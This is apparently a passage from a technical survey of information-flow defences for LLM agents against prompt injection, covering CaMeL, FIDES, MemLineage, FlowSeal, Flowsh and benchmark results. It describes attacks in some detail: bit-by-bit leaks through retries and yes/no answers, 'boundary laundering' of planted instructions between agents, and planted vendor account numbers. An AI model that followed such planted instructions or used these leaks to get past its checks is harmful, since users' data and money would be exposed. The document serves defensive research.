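Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. The first occurs because the interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch it takes, so Fenton's program can leak a secret. In their example, the secret is whether a bank balance exceeds some threshold. CaMeL blocks an email sent directly inside a branch that depends on the secret, but the email goes out if the program passes the answer through two variables, as Fenton's does. The second leak comes from code outside the interpreter that lets the planner retry after a failure. Each attempt reveals one bit, which is whether a policy blocked it, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

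### FIDES: hiding and inspecting variables

The FIDES planner of Costa and colleagues chooses one action at a time, so it can respond to some of what it finds. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation so far. It leaves a field visible if showing it would not raise the conversation's label. Otherwise, it stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only a name, such as `#read_emails_0.subject`. The planner can then do three things with the variable:

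- **Pass it to a tool.** FIDES substitutes the stored value, which keeps its own label. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient for a message but accept an untrusted text.
- **Query it.** A quarantined model answers a question about the contents, and FIDES stores the answer in a new variable with the combined label.
- **Inspect it.** FIDES adds the contents to the planner's prompt and raises the conversation's label, which may rule out later tool calls.

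*SPIDES* (2026) applies the same operations to agents that use a web browser, but its policy is more lenient after an inspection. An agent that has read untrusted text may not transfer money, but it may still send information to anyone allowed to read it. The assistant could therefore still email the partner about the dentist after reading the vendor's page, as long as the partner was allowed to read everything the planner had seen. The email's label would do less harm, although it would be no more precise.

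Another system, *APPA* (2026), is closer to `toLabeled`. It works with an ordinary single-model agent and opens an isolated branch of the conversation only when needed. It does not undo a branch's actions in the outside world.

### How much a yes/no answer can carry

Some tasks require the planner to know something about the hidden text. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. FIDES can handle this as follows:

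1. The planner fetches the emails, which stay hidden.
2. It has the quarantined model answer yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. It inspects the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another hidden variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

FIDES includes the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no but block untrusted text. The software that runs the quarantined model allows only replies of the required type. A yes or no therefore carries at most one bit, and a choice from eight options carries at most three bits.

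This bound limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but not how much harm each can do. A false "yes" to whether an email requests a meeting creates an unwanted calendar entry, while a false "yes" to whether the vendor has confirmed its new bank account could release the payment. A yes/no answer is therefore safe only if the user could accept either outcome, even if an attacker chose it.

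A series of yes/no answers can also reveal a whole stored value. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, so 27 answers are enough to identify it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts FIDES to agents that operate a computer and lets the planner check yes/no variables. Because repeated checks could reveal everything hidden, it limits each task to 15 steps and 70 turns and the reuse of any variable to five times, although five yes/no answers can still distinguish 32 possibilities.

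### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo. They left out constrained answers, which few of the tasks needed. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The ordinary planner reads every tool result, so when checks are on, the union rule applies to the whole conversation. Task completion was measured in runs without an attack, and the attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark misjudged.

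| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

With checks on, both planners stopped every attack, but FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Hiding text therefore recovers some, but not all, of the task completion lost to the union rule. FIDES with GPT-4o completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 84% for the unprotected planner. In the travel environment, FIDES did worse than the ordinary planner because the policies already allowed many tools to run on untrusted input, and GPT-4o sometimes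 mishandled the variables.

The labels in this test were unusually favourable. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, and trusted otherwise. Developers of a deployed system cannot know which fields attackers will use, so they would have to mark more fields as untrusted or miss some attacks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL also did well on AgentDojo in 2025, with much better security than filters or warnings in the prompt and a fairly modest loss of completed tasks. Losses were larger in later tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, and none of the 629 attacks succeeded. But when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves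 the number of banking tasks it completes.

Peters-Gill and colleagues published the most recent results in October 2026. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, each running CaMeL, and tested five models with 949 attack runs each. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. However, the researchers warn that stronger attacks adapted to their target have succeeded against every leading model in a large public test.

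On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about maintaining industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests ran with all security policies switched off, so no label caused a refusal. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing the data.

### Separate fields in memory

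AgentDojo's tasks are single requests, so these tests do not show how hidden variables work in a memory that lasts for months. SPA, which does keep hidden results between requests, still lost nearly half of its completed tasks when tracking was on, but it gives each stored result a single label. The overnight job in the running example could instead store separate fields:

| Description the planner sees | Hidden value | Trust label | Permitted readers |
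|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist's appointment, from the calendar | Tuesday at 3 p.m. | Trusted | User, partner |
| Vendor's account number, from its web page | The attacker's number | Untrusted | User, partner |
| Salary figures, from the user's message | The figures | Trusted | User, accountant |

When the user asks the assistant to email the appointment to the partner and pay the vendor, the planner reads only the first column and writes:

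```
appointment := recall("dentist's appointment")
account     := recall("vendor's account number")
send_email(to = partner, body = appointment)
pay(to = account)
```

The check allows the email because its text and recipient are trusted and the partner may read the appointment. It refuses the payment because the account number is untrusted. Keeping the fields separate therefore avoids overtainting the email while preserving the label that stops the payment. The salary figures don't affect either action because the program never retrieves them.

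This works only if the system blocks only the payment. A checker that rejects whole plans, as SPA's does, would block the email too, unless the user made two separate requests.

The system also has to fill each field from its own source. Ordinary code could copy the appointment from the calendar, and a quarantined model that reads only the vendor's page could extract the number. The code can tell the two sources apart because they arrive through different tools. If a model read all the notes to decide which field each belonged to, the vendor's page could influence that decision.

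Separate fields can also preserve an older, trusted value. If the user typed in the vendor's account number last year, the store can keep it beside the new one instead of overwriting it in a merge. The assistant could then pay the old account, which would be right in this case but wrong if the vendor really had changed banks.

Hiding some fields can lead an agent to decide on less evidence than the user expects. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the amounts and dates, which had trusted labels, and hid the untrusted text attached to each payment. GPT-4o treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading that text. No untrusted text influenced the decision, but the hidden text might have explained the payment.

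### When the next step depends on a note

A planner that sees only descriptions cannot carry out a request such as "do whatever the vendor's last message asks". Costa and colleagues classified a task as *data-dependent* if no fixed sequence of tool calls could solve it for all possible data. They counted about 20 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, including more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file taints the conversation, and the checks then block the transfer, as the designers intended.

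The planner can prepare for some cases. For example, it could write separate branches for an invoice, a reminder and a complaint, and ask the quarantined model which of these the message is. If the message instead announces that the vendor has merged with another firm, none of the branches fits. The planner could respond if it read the message, but its later actions would then be untrusted.

A planner may also fail to notice that it has the wrong data. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe cases in which one agent could not find readings for the requested machine or dates and returned readings for a similar machine or period instead. The requesting agent's program continued as if they were correct. An assistant could likewise retrieve the payment terms of a different vendor with a similar name, and a planner that saw only "vendor's payment terms" could not tell.

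### Text that does not fit into fields

Unlike an appointment or an account number, a description of how the user's relationship with the vendor has changed over a year has no obvious field, because its value lies in combining many notes. A quarantined model can write this description, but the union rule gives the whole text one label. The assistant can show the text to the user or pass it to another quarantined call. If the user wants to act on one sentence, the overtainting is the same as in the original summary.

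Merging hidden notes spreads labels as fast as merging visible ones. Hiding the notes keeps the planner's prompt clean, but the share of stored notes that the planner can use in a payment still shrinks.

### Descriptions written from untrusted text

The planner has to read the descriptions, so an attacker who can influence them can reach the planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, had a quarantined model summarise it, and asked a third agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the database, and the coordinator's program copied it into the request along with the summary. The third agent treats the coordinator's requests as its user's, so its planner read the instruction as trusted text and also emailed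 the applicants' details to an outside address.

They call this *boundary laundering*, and it caused every successful attack on CaMeL in their AgentDojo tests. They also proved that whenever agents call one another as tools and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will put that data into another agent's instructions, assuming that users can ask for any combination of tool calls. Their solution splits each message into instructions, which may not depend on any tool output, and all other values, which travel separately, hidden and with their labels. With this rule, no attack succeeded, and task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

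A memory store is a similar boundary between one session and the next. Suppose the quarantined model reads the vendor's page and describes the stored number as "account the user confirmed by phone". The check would still refuse the payment, because the number is labelled untrusted. But the description could contain an instruction, such as to send the user's other notes somewhere. Under the union rule, the description is untrusted, and so is everything the planner does after reading it, including the email about the dentist. If the system leaves the description unlabelled, the attacker can influence a planner that the system trusts. The description can therefore cause the overtainting or undertainting it was meant to prevent.

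Code can write safe descriptions from facts that the attacker does not control. FIDES names a variable after the tool that produced it, a sequence number and the field. These names are enough within one task, but after a year the store might hold hundreds of web pages whose names differ only in the sequence number. Before it retrieves anything, a planner can write a more helpful description based on the user's request, such as "bank details for the March invoice". This does not work for emails and other material that arrives without a request.

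The quarantined model could instead file each note under one of 16 fixed categories, which would give an attacker at most four bits per note. Designers would need to choose the categories carefully, because a page filed under "user's standing instructions" could mislead the planner even if it contained no commands.

Hidden text can also affect the planner through search. If the store finds notes by comparing the request with their hidden text, an attacker can write a page that matches many requests and so influence which descriptions the planner sees. Searching only the descriptions prevents this, but then the assistant can't find a note by details missing from its description.

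## Deciding when a label may be lowered

Keeping the vendor's account number in its own field stops its untrusted label from spreading to the email about the dentist, but the number stays untrusted as long as the store keeps it. If the vendor really has changed banks and the user has confirmed the new number by phone, SPA would still reject the payment because its labels can only rise.

A usable system therefore needs a controlled way to lower labels. *Endorsement* means treating untrusted data as trusted after a check, and *declassification* means releasing confidential data after a check. Ordinary programs need this too, such as the password checker that Sabelfeld and Sands describe in *Declassification*. Even a refused login reveals a little about the password, because the visitor learns that the guess was wrong, so noninterference would forbid any program like this.

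If labels only rise, a sound tracker ensures that untrusted text cannot affect a payment. With endorsement, which lowers a label after a check, it ensures only that untrusted text cannot affect a payment without passing the check, so the guarantee is no better than the check. Sabelfeld and Sands observe that the more a program declassifies, the weaker its guarantee becomes. The program still complies with its policy after a release is added, because the policy now permits that release.

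### Releases that an attacker cannot steer

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, proposed a condition for releasing secrets safely: an attacker may see what the system releases but must have no influence over it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain the condition with a one-line program in which z is secret, while x and y are public:

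```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change x controls whether the release happens, and one who can get another secret copied into z controls what the program releases. The declassification is *robust* if the attacker can do neither. The attacker then learns no more by interfering with the program than by watching it, so a reviewer only has to check what the program releases when nobody attacks it.

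For a stored note, x is the decision to send something and z is the text. When the user asks the assistant to send the partner the dentist appointment, the decision comes from the user. If the text comes straight from the calendar, the release is robust. If it comes from the overnight summary, the release is not robust, even if the assistant sends only the sentence about the dentist. The model had read the vendor's page when it wrote that sentence, and the page could have contained an instruction to add the salary figures. An overly broad "untrusted" label can therefore block payments and also the release of confidential data.

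A robust release can still be a mistake. If the user asks the assistant to send the salary figures to the wrong person, the release is robust because no attacker influenced it.

The condition is also too strict for many useful programs. A password checker, for example, has to act on a guess from an untrusted user. Myers and colleagues therefore add an endorsement step and a weaker guarantee, *qualified robustness*, which allows for an endorsed value being anything. In the vendor example, once the account number is endorsed, the attacker still cannot influence the rest of the payment, but the guarantee no longer covers who receives the money.

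### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort the rules for declassification by four questions: what the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. They suggest that the same questions apply to endorsement. For two of the assistant's stored notes, the answers might be:

| Question | Releasing the salary figures | Trusting the vendor's account number |
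|---|---|---|
| What? | The average salary, but no individual one | The number, but nothing else on the vendor's page |
| Who? | The user | The user, and never the model that wrote the note |
| Where? | In the code that sends reports | In the check before a payment, and never in the overnight summary job |
| When? | After the accountant has signed off the accounts | After the bank has confirmed the account holder's name |

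A rule that answers only one of these questions can fail. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop release up to four digits of a card number with each purchase, for its records. The policy limits what the shop releases but not who picks the digits, so an attacker can ask for different digits each time and assemble a 16-digit number in four purchases. An agent with memory could receive those four requests weeks apart, so a limit that resets each session would not stop the attack. The memory store has to record what it has already released from each note.

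They also warn that a permitted release can hide another leak, as when a program applies a rule meant for encrypted data to the unencrypted original. Approving a whole note carries the same risk if the user looked at only part of it.

### Rules for single arguments

Besides its lineage graph, *MemLineage* describes rules that name which sources may supply each argument of a sensitive tool. The recipient of a bank transfer, for example, may come from a trusted bill or from the user's current request. A to-do item from an outside source may appear in the same prompt, but it may not supply the recipient. If the planner proposes a value from a source that the rule does not allow, the system can:

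- refuse the call
- ask the user
- remove the untrusted text and let the planner try again
- replace the value with one from a permitted source.

In the paper's 13 constructed cases with mixed sources, which involved bank transfers, emails, files and web services, these rules allowed nine legitimate actions and blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. A single label for the whole prompt allowed none of the legitimate actions. In the banking cases, a transfer based on a trusted bill went through despite an unrelated outside note in the prompt. When an attacker had changed the recipient, or both the recipient and the amount, the system restored the bill's values. When the only evidence came from outside, it blocked the transfer.

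In a small trial with a live model, gpt-5.3-codex, none of six attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks succeeded under any version of MemLineage. The model completed five of the six tasks when bad values were replaced, four when the call was refused, and four when the untrusted text was removed and the model retried. Retrying also led to about five refused calls per case, because the model often repeated the same bad request.

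The replacement values in this trial were the benchmark's own correct answers, which stood in for trusted records such as invoices from a bank. The results show how well argument rules can work when a trusted value exists, but not how often an assistant would have one.

The rules also leave a gap that robust declassification would not. They control what goes into a payment but not whether the payment happens, so the system in effect endorses the planner's decision to pay. The planner reads the vendor's page before it chooses a tool, so the page could lead it to pay a bill that the user meant to dispute, even if the amount and account are correct.

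### A model as judge

Whether information can be released sometimes depends on its meaning, which a rule based on sources cannot account for. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, from September 2026, presents a privacy system called FlowSeal that uses a second language model, the judge, to make this decision. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing message. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient is not on a trusted list, the code sends those records and the proposed message to the judge, which outputs "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". The judge never receives the conversation, so the person asking for the information cannot influence it directly.

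The paper proves that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an outsider unless the judge wrongly answers "SAFE". The proof covers the code around the judge, and only experiments can show how often the judge is wrong.

One experiment replaced the judge with a fixed answer. In the attack, an outsider asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, which made a request for private information look like ordinary teamwork.

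| Judge | Private items leaked under attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always "BLOCKED" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always "SAFE" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Without a judge to lower labels, the agent completed no tasks, partly because the simulated owners of the data ignored its requests for permission. The judge made the system usable and prevented most of the leaks. A judge that blocks everything should leak nothing, so its 1.3% leak rate probably reflects scoring errors or a route around the check. Differences of a percentage point therefore mean little.

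Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of private items. The judge mainly missed paraphrases, and it sometimes blocked messages that named a record without revealing its contents. In tests where the owner was willing to consent, only 32.7% of the requested items reached the recipient under FlowSeal, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences, at least partly because the agent asked for consent less often. The paper also mentions an untested attack that splits a secret across several messages, each of which looks harmless to the judge.

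These error rates may not carry over to endorsement. FlowSeal's judge compares the user's records with a message the agent wrote, and the tests exclude prompt injection. A judge deciding whether to trust the vendor's page would have to read the attacker's text, which might include instructions to the judge. Even a judge that ignored those instructions could not tell from an account number whose account it is.

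### Asking a person

*Flowsh*, the command shell from November 2026, leaves approval to the user but prompts them only when labels cannot show that an action is safe. A command's combined label covers the agent's conversation and the files and websites the command reads.

When the command writes a file, Flowsh saves the label in the file's metadata, so it persists across sessions and restarts. If the file already existed, Flowsh combines the old label with the new one. This closes the gap Landwehr found in how ADEPT-50 handled existing files. But each file has only one label, so one line from the vendor's page would make a whole file of notes untrusted.

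Flowsh holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer until the command ends. If the labels permit the changes, Flowsh applies them. If not, the user accepts or rejects them all together. A web request can't be undone, so Flowsh blocks a doubtful one before it is sent, and the agent can ask the user for permission to retry. A command may send secret data to any website if nothing untrusted has influenced the command, which is the idea behind robust declassification. Otherwise, the website must be a permitted reader of the data.

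The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks of their own and the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark. The agent attempted each task three times. A simulated approver rejected every action that an attack had influenced and approved everything else.

| System | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed office task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task |
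|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every command | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Tracks only the agent's context | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Flowsh cut approvals per completed task 5.8-fold on office work and 22.5-fold on Terminal-Bench, compared with a baseline that requires approval for every command. Task completion fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points, respectively. The drop in approvals is large partly because the baseline requires approval even for commands that only read files.

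Comparing Flowsh with a tracker that watches only the agent's context shows the value of also watching files and websites. The simpler tracker cannot determine what a command has read, so it marks every command's output as both untrusted and secret and asks for approval each time. It completed the same share of Terminal-Bench tasks as Flowsh but needed about 22 times as many approvals. With no approver available, it completed 35.3% of office tasks and 21.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks, while Flowsh completed 58.8% and 61.8%. Neither let any attack succeed in that setting, although the tests gave the attacker full control of the model's output once the model had read the planted text.

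In completed office tasks, Flowsh requested approval only in those that combined untrusted and confidential data, where it averaged 2.5 requests per task. Without an approver, the agent completed only six of 27 attempts at such tasks. A personal assistant's memory contains a lot of both kinds of data, so the assistant would probably need more approvals than the overall average. Only two of the 17 office tasks spanned more than one session, so the tests provide little evidence about labels that accumulate over months.

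### Approval fatigue

Real users are less reliable than the simulated approver. *Flowsh*, citing Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, reports that users approve about 93% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and pay less attention as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Users may have a high approval rate because most prompts are harmless, so the rate alone does not prove that they make mistakes. A blind test by Anthropic, described by the software vendor Hyrax, measured mistakes more directly by replacing one prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

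Fewer prompts might therefore make each one more useful. At the rates measured on Terminal-Bench, a user would see 50 prompts after about five completed tasks if the agent asked before every command, but after about 116 with Flowsh. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack, so the user would not have had to approve harmless requests first. But nobody has tested whether users judge Flowsh's requests any better, and *Flowsh* leaves open whether the information the system can show about a command's effects would help them.

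Having users approve larger units of work also reduces prompts. Anthropic describes a Claude Code mode in which the user reviews the agent's whole plan before anything happens. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, such as disliking the approach. A plan also cannot show a value that the agent has not yet found, so a step such as "Pay the vendor using the stored account number" looks the same whether or not an attacker planted the number.

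### What an approval covers

Suppose the assistant asks whether it may pay the vendor at the new account, and the user says yes. The answer could cover this payment, the account number or the whole note. The user's convenience and the damage from a mistake both grow with the scope:

| The approval covers | If the number is genuine | If the attacker planted it |
|---|---|---|
| This payment | The assistant must ask again next month | One payment goes to the attacker |
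| This number, for payments to this vendor | Later payments go through | Every payment goes to the attacker until someone notices |
| The whole note | Anything in the note can support an action | The attacker also controls the amount, the due date and anything else the note contains |

Flowsh takes the narrowest approach. Permission for a web request lasts for one command, and a file keeps its untrusted label even when the user has allowed the agent to write it. The next command that reads the file is therefore untrusted too, and a mistaken approval does not make the data look safe.

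Even so, a single approved action can have lasting effects. Eleven of the 19 attacks in Flowsh's tests tried to change a file that runs code later, such as one that runs whenever the user opens a new shell. If the user approved that change, the attacker's code could run repeatedly, including outside Flowsh, where nothing checks the file's label.

Approving a value once saves the user from being asked again, but the approval should apply to that exact value, not to the field that holds it. Otherwise, an attacker could wait for the user to approve the genuine value and then replace it. The store should also record what the value was approved for, because a value that is safe to display in a report may not be safe to use in a payment.

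Approving a note is riskiest when the note is a summary. If 5% of the original notes are untrusted, a summary of 100 notes draws on about five untrusted ones. A user who checks the account number and approves the summary has also approved the other four sources without seeing them. The next summary then inherits a trusted label under the union rule. The tracker handles every later step correctly, but each step starts from a wrong label. A mistaken endorsement can spread through memory as taint does, but it makes harmful data look trusted instead of making harmless data look suspicious.

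Undoing a mistaken endorsement is as hard as deleting a record, because the system has to find every summary written from the endorsed note since the approval and recompute its label. This requires a record of lineage and of each endorsement. If the store has kept only the final labels, the system cannot identify which notes became trusted because of the mistake. Correcting the labels also does not recover a payment that has already been sent.

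In the running example, an argument rule could allow only account numbers that the user has entered. The assistant would then pay the old account or refuse, and either way the attacker would not get the money. But if the vendor had really changed accounts, the rule would block the new number until the user entered it. A model acting as judge would have no grounds to reject the attacker's number, because it looks like any other account number.

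A person could catch the fraud, but probably not from a prompt that asks only "Pay the vendor?" The prompt would need to say that the account number came from a web page and differs from the one the user saved last year. The user could then call the vendor at a phone number from an old invoice. The phone number on the page isn't safe to use, because an attacker who can change the account number there can also change the phone number, then answer the call and confirm the payment. Robust declassification requires that an attacker have no influence over a release. Endorsement similarly requires that the evidence for trusting a value not come from the source under suspicion.
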